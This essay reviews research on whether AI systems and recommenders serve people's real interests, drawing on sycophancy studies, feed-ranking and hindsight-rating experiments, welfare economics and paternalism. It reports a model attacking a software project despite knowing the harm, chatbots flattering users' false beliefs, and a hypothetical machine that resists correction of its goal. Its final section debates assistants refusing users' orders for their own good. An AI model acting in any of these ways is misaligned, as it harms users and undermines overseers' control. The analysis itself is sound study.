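The idea that a system could know what people want and not act on it is older than chatbots. A wish-granting machine clever enough to be dangerous should understand a request to fulfil someone's values, but people at MIRI argued that this wouldn't make it safe to ask, because "the genie knows, but doesn't care". A 2017 MIRI research agenda, quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, compares the machine to people who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

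The makers couldn't just tell the machine to adopt the right goal once it is clever enough to understand that goal. They would have to give the instruction while the machine still understood very little, and so define "the right goal" by some measure it could already apply. The machine would then use that measure to judge every later change to its goals, including any change that would correct a slight error in the measure.

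A machine that took "make people happy" to mean putting everyone on a drip of drugs need not be confused, though one objection is that it would be too confused to be powerful. It could predict exactly how people would protest, but the protest would not affect its choice if its goal measured only pleasure. Barnett reads MIRI's Rob Bensinger as making this point, that the machine gives too much weight to the goal it has and none to what its makers meant by it.

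A better objection is that the argument depends on programmers writing the goal by hand before the machine understands language. Language models first learn what people mean, and developers then train them to act on it. Training could therefore tie a chatbot's behaviour to its existing understanding of what helps people, and Barnett points out that GPT-4 already does what its users intend in most ordinary cases. This weakens the argument considerably for present systems. But developers still need some measure of good behaviour to train on, and thumbs-up ratings fit "what he will approve of" (the human simulator) at least as well as "what will help him" (the direct translator).

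The argument also shows only that a model can know something without acting on it, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) simulated a security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. They found that the model often attacked even where, when asked separately, it said this would harm real people. Six of the seven models they tested showed this gap. However, training also shapes a model's answers to such questions, so an answer may reflect what questioners approve of rather than information the model uses while it works.

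Training can also narrow the gap. When Meta updated Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, agreement with users' false beliefs fell tenfold, but Pandey found the same shared heads in both versions. Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy, which cut it by 93% in one and 46% in the other. The error signal was about as easy to read afterwards as before. In these cases, training seems to have changed how the models used the information much more than whether they had it.

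### Facts and interests

Nearly all of this evidence concerns capital cities, sums and exam questions. Researchers choose these topics because they can check the answers, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover few of the open-ended tasks where checking is hard. Researchers can also check whether a packet a week harms the smoker's lungs, but not whether he would be better off hearing so tonight, when he has just argued with his daughter.

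Removing the user's opinion makes a test of facts cleaner, because what someone believes about the capital of Australia doesn't affect what it is. But a person's opinion about her own life is evidence about her interests, and on a desire theory of well-being it can be part of what makes the answer true. Suppose the chatbot advises the commuter to take the job in the distant city, but advises her to stay if she adds that she thinks she should be near her mother. By the standard of the neutral test, this change looks like flattery. It may equally be good advice, since her remark is the chatbot's only information about how much the visits matter to her.

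The internal signals may not carry over to such questions either. When Pandey replaced facts with contested opinions, many of the same heads were active, but they wrote in a direction almost unrelated to the one for factual error (absolute cosine similarity below 0.14). *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B represents flattery about facts and flattery about opinions in a fairly unified way, while Llama-3.1-8B keeps them more distinct. A detector trained on users' factual errors might therefore miss a user's mistake about his own life.

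## What could reveal interests that behaviour hides?

A record of purchases or clicks leaves out much of what matters to a person. Researchers have tried to learn more by asking people about their values, treating some actions as better evidence than others, collecting ratings once people know the consequences, and working out the motives behind what people do. Each method, like any inference from behaviour, needs an assumption about how its evidence relates to what people want.

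### Asking people what they value

The 2025 Twitter study asked people about one tweet at a time, which no platform could do for every post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) asked about general values instead, using Schwartz's list of 19. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each value. The user weights each value from −1 to 1, and the post's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by those weights. If a woman sets caring at 1 and wealth at −0.5, a post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 5 points.

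In one experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own feed, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X's algorithm, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much weight the ranking gave each value. They recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider, and 62% if they had moved several.

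So a ranking can reflect people's declared values closely enough for them to notice. But the experiments didn't test whether people preferred the new feed or were better off with it, and each lasted a single session. The method also assumes that people want to read about what they value. A nurse may value caring above everything else but want to read jokes after a shift. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the average correlation between their settings and their questionnaire answers was 0.39, so what people value is only a rough guide to what they want in a feed.

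People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help them answer. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors. But urgency had almost no correlation with their choices, while the effort of writing a reply correlated fairly strongly (0.60). A rule that weighted the factors by participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on people's choices predicted 61.3%.

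Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour rather than surveys. The differences are small, though, and participants had ranked effort almost as high as urgency (average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06). The test also favours behaviour because it scores each rule by how well it predicts choices. People can be wrong about why they make a choice and still be right about what they want. The smoker might blame stress for a purchase he made out of habit, and still sincerely wish to stop.

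Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared the news young Americans said they wanted with the news they reacted to. Participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and respond as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would like in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave more coins to high-quality sources but showed no such preference in their reactions.

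The researchers screened out people without this gap, so the study can't show how common it is. Their threshold for the gap was also low. People qualified if they reacted to a low-quality post of a kind they had given at most one coin, when an even split would have given each post 1.25 coins.

In interviews, the same 20 people built feeds for an invented 18-year-old, which Kim and colleagues hoped would reduce the temptation to look good. These feeds put trustworthy sources near the top. They mixed sources from the left and the right about as much as a feed ranked by engagement did, though they leaned left on average, while the engagement-ranked feed leaned right. But what people think an 18-year-old ought to read may differ from what they want to read themselves.

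When people's words and behaviour don't match, Lai and colleagues treat the words as mistaken, while Kim and colleagues treat the behaviour as misleading. The mismatch alone doesn't show which is the better guide to people's interests.

### Better kinds of behaviour

A platform could instead rely on actions that people are more likely to take deliberately. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one such action as an "anchor" for interpreting all the others. Twitter users could click "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, and the researchers assumed that nobody does this to a notification they value.

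Suppose users click "See less often" on 2% of the notifications they don't value, and on 0.2% of the notifications that lead them to reply. If the 2% rate also holds for unwanted notifications that get a reply, then a tenth of the notifications with replies were unwanted and users valued the other 90%. Nobody can observe a rate like the 2% directly, so the researchers estimated it by assuming that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose.

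The researchers fitted the model to three days of Twitter data. An early version treated clicking on a notification as a bad sign, lowering the estimated chance that the user valued it from an assumed 50% to 32%. This version ignored that people often click on a notification to find out what it is, and only then ask to see less of it. Suppose users make this request for 1.4% of the notifications they click on, and only for unwanted ones. If they make it for 2% of the unwanted notifications they click on, then 70% of the clicked notifications were unwanted. If clicking first raises that rate to 4%, only 35% were. When the researchers allowed for this effect, the estimated chance that the user valued a clicked notification rose to 65%.

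The researchers judged the final model by whether its ranking of actions seemed sensible, and left a comparison with users' survey answers as a further test. The model estimated a 93% chance that a user valued a notification she replied to. Later evidence from X suggests that this is too high when people are arguing. Someone who can't resist correcting a stranger may never click "See less often", so using that click as the anchor would miss the problem.

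Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use return visits. They assume that a worthwhile visit makes people more likely to come back for a long time, while the pull of moreish content fades quickly. In their model, the rate at which a user arrives at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−s))]

Here μ is a background rate, and the sum runs over the times s of all earlier visits. Each visit triggers an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through benefit. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, and the benefit effect fades at the slower rate β₂.

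Suppose α₁ and α₂ are both 0.4, β₁ is 4, β₂ is 1, and time is in days. Just after a visit, impulse raises the arrival rate by 1.6 visits a day and benefit raises it by 0.4. A day later, impulse adds only 0.03 and benefit adds 0.15. A return soon after a visit is therefore mostly evidence of impulse, while a return a day later is mostly evidence of benefit.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that arrival times can separate the effects of impulse and benefit if the two effects fade at different speeds and the content is varied enough. The proof also requires that what a user sees does not depend on when she visited before, but ordinary recommenders respond to past visits. In a test with simulated users, the method found the content that benefited them most. Ranking by engagement produced only about half as much benefit when impulse and benefit conflicted even slightly. The simulated users behaved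 as the model assumes people do, so the experiment tested the calculation but could not test that assumption.

The smoker has come back to the corner shop almost every evening for two years, so this method could easily count his habit as a benefit. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. The method could also miss a real benefit, because a woman who mends her tap after watching one good video may have no reason to return.

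### Ratings after the consequences

When a user gives advice a thumbs-up straight away, she is partly rating what she expects to happen if she follows it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. A chatbot advises a customer, who decides whether to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as the customer finding that the new television lacks the resolution he needed. Someone rates the advice only after this simulation, and training uses that rating.

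The chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because raising the customer's hopes doesn't improve the simulated television. This remains true even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

For training, a language model played the customers and gave the ratings. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people, each with a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable item scored −1. Buying a suitable item scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

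| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one was giving much worse advice. This is good evidence for delaying ratings when a later fact can show whether the advice was sound. But the experimenters had told each customer what to want. A simulation for the smoker would have to cover decades and then predict how he would judge them. In old age he might regret every packet or be glad of the pleasure. The advice might also have changed the standard he uses to judge it, as the conspiracy theories changed Bob's.

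### Looking for motives

Another approach is to ask why someone behaves as they do. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) present their method as a response to the inversion problem. A language model records plain observations from a person's chats or computer screen. It then groups observations that recur or conflict and proposes a motive for each group. One observation can belong to several groups. The model groups the motives in the same way, so its later conclusions draw on longer periods.

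For example, a student might ask a chatbot to do an overdue assignment in the same week that she asks how to get into research and takes on several other commitments. An assistant that looks only at the task would finish the assignment, while one that infers that she loves learning but has too little time might protect some hours in her calendar for study.

The researchers collected 174 ratings of such conclusions on a scale from −3 to 3. The new method scored 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an earlier one. Its accuracy score was somewhat lower (1.30 against 1.72), though Zhao and colleagues say the extra depth did not reduce accuracy. In another test, 12 people let the system observe their computers for at least four days. Actions based on the inferred motives better addressed participants' underlying needs and were just as useful in the short term.

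An explanation can seem deep and still be false. The student may want the prestige of a research career but find the subject dull, which would fit the same observations. The language model's selection between these explanations has to rely on its training on what people write about students. If she accepts the kinder one, that shows she finds it plausible, but not that it explains what she did. This matters most for motives that users had not noticed themselves, which Zhao and colleagues hope to find. A stricter test would check whether she spends the protected hours studying, although an exhausted student who loves learning might sleep instead.

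### Is there a true preference to uncover?

Each of these methods sets aside some choices or statements as misleading. Behavioural welfare economists, who study what is good for people who choose inconsistently, have tried to find a principled way to do this. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that starts from choices alone. If someone never picks gum when cigarettes are on offer, the method counts cigarettes as better for him, but if he picks cigarettes under some conditions and gum under others, his choices don't rank them.

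The smoker buys cigarettes when he is alone and leaves without them when his daughter is there, so his choices don't show whether buying is better for him. To settle this, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that involve a mistake, such as misperceiving the options. If the craving makes him overestimate how good the next cigarette will be, an economist could discard the choices he makes alone and keep those he makes with his daughter. But another economist could discard the choices he makes with her instead, arguing that he is only trying to look good to her.

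Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that repairs of this kind always rely on a judgement from outside people's preferences, because someone has to decide which conditions distort a choice. Similarly, they argue that a survey can't ask about every possible comparison, so whoever writes the questions needs some prior idea of what people might value.

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raise a deeper objection to "preference purification", their term for trying to strip errors out of people's choices. They say it treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the faults would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. They see no good psychological reason to think that such an agent exists.

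Suppose a woman takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. She could do this without misreading a label or reasoning badly. She may just want different things depending on what she sees first. If so, correcting all her errors would not produce a single preference. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that their method only sorts choices and needs no inner agent, but they would still need a reason to call a choice a mistake. It is hard to give such a reason without saying what the person was trying to get.

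Psychological research supports some of this doubt. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question or making a choice. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. After choosing between two things, they often value the chosen one more than before. If preferences form this way, sliders and coin tasks may partly create the preferences they are meant to measure.

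But choosing changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. This gives us good reason to doubt that the woman in the cafeteria has a hidden ranking of cake and fruit, but much weaker reason to doubt that the smoker cares about his daughter. The objection also doesn't affect hedonism, because the toaster that shocks the amnesic patient hurts him whether or not he prefers the other toaster.

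### Recording values and reasons

Edelman and colleagues propose replacing preferences with "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and why. A preference ranking might show that the smoker puts his health above cigarettes. A thick model would add that he wants to be healthy so that he can be there for his daughter. Thick models are also meant to separate lasting values from addictions, passing tastes and social pressure.

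Knowing people's reasons can help an assistant with cases that nobody has asked about. If the smoker wants to be healthy for his daughter's sake, a clinic that keeps him away from her for three months may suit him badly, even if it has the best results. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, an assistant asked about health learns that the user means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. This approach allows for conflicting values, so it does not require a perfectly consistent inner agent. When values conflict, though, an assistant can't tell from the reasons behind them how much each one should count.

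Someone also has to decide what qualifies as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling people what to say. This works for clear cases such as compulsive scrolling. It helps less with the woman of eighty-eight who has thought it through and decided to keep smoking. One designer might record her smoking as an addiction, and another as a pleasure she has knowingly chosen. The reasons people give can also be wrong, as the email study suggests. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

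### Overruling what people choose

Suppose an assistant has good evidence that the smoker wants to quit, and refuses his order for cigarettes. The smoker could call this paternalism, interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. He might object that the assistant has misjudged what is good for him. He might also object that the decision is his even if the assistant is right, and better evidence about his interests would not answer that second objection.

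Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to avoid the charge by making the guidance voluntary. They argue that chatbot companies should offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would state its aims and explain any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it. The argument is partly practical, since heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it.

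These safeguards answer much of the objection, because people who ask for advice and can ignore it still make the decision themselves. But the people who would benefit most may never turn the mode on. The mode's designers also have to choose an account of well-being. Anderson and colleagues say that they are not committed to a single philosophical doctrine, but they define well-being by how a person's life goes over the longer term and treat momentary pleasure as an incomplete guide to it. Someone who knowingly prefers a shorter and more enjoyable life might disagree. Anderson and colleagues also compare a good adviser to a parent who refuses a child's demands for candy, but critics of paternalism object to being treated like children.

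Leaving people's choices alone is not neutral either when a company has designed the options. A feed that ranks videos by how long people watch already favours their impulse to keep watching over their wish to go to bed. Its designers may never have told users this or offered them an alternative, in which case users have less say than in the mode that Anderson and colleagues propose.

The right to overrule the assistant raises the problem of the two selves again. The smoker might choose the coach on Sunday, after talking to his daughter, and switch it off at the counter on Monday. The assistant could let him decide in advance whether switching it off takes effect at once or only the next morning. If he chose the delay, an assistant that refused to switch the coach off on Monday evening would be following his earlier instruction over his later one. That is easier to defend than imposing a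 stranger's idea of a good life, although the smoker might still have been wrong on Sunday.
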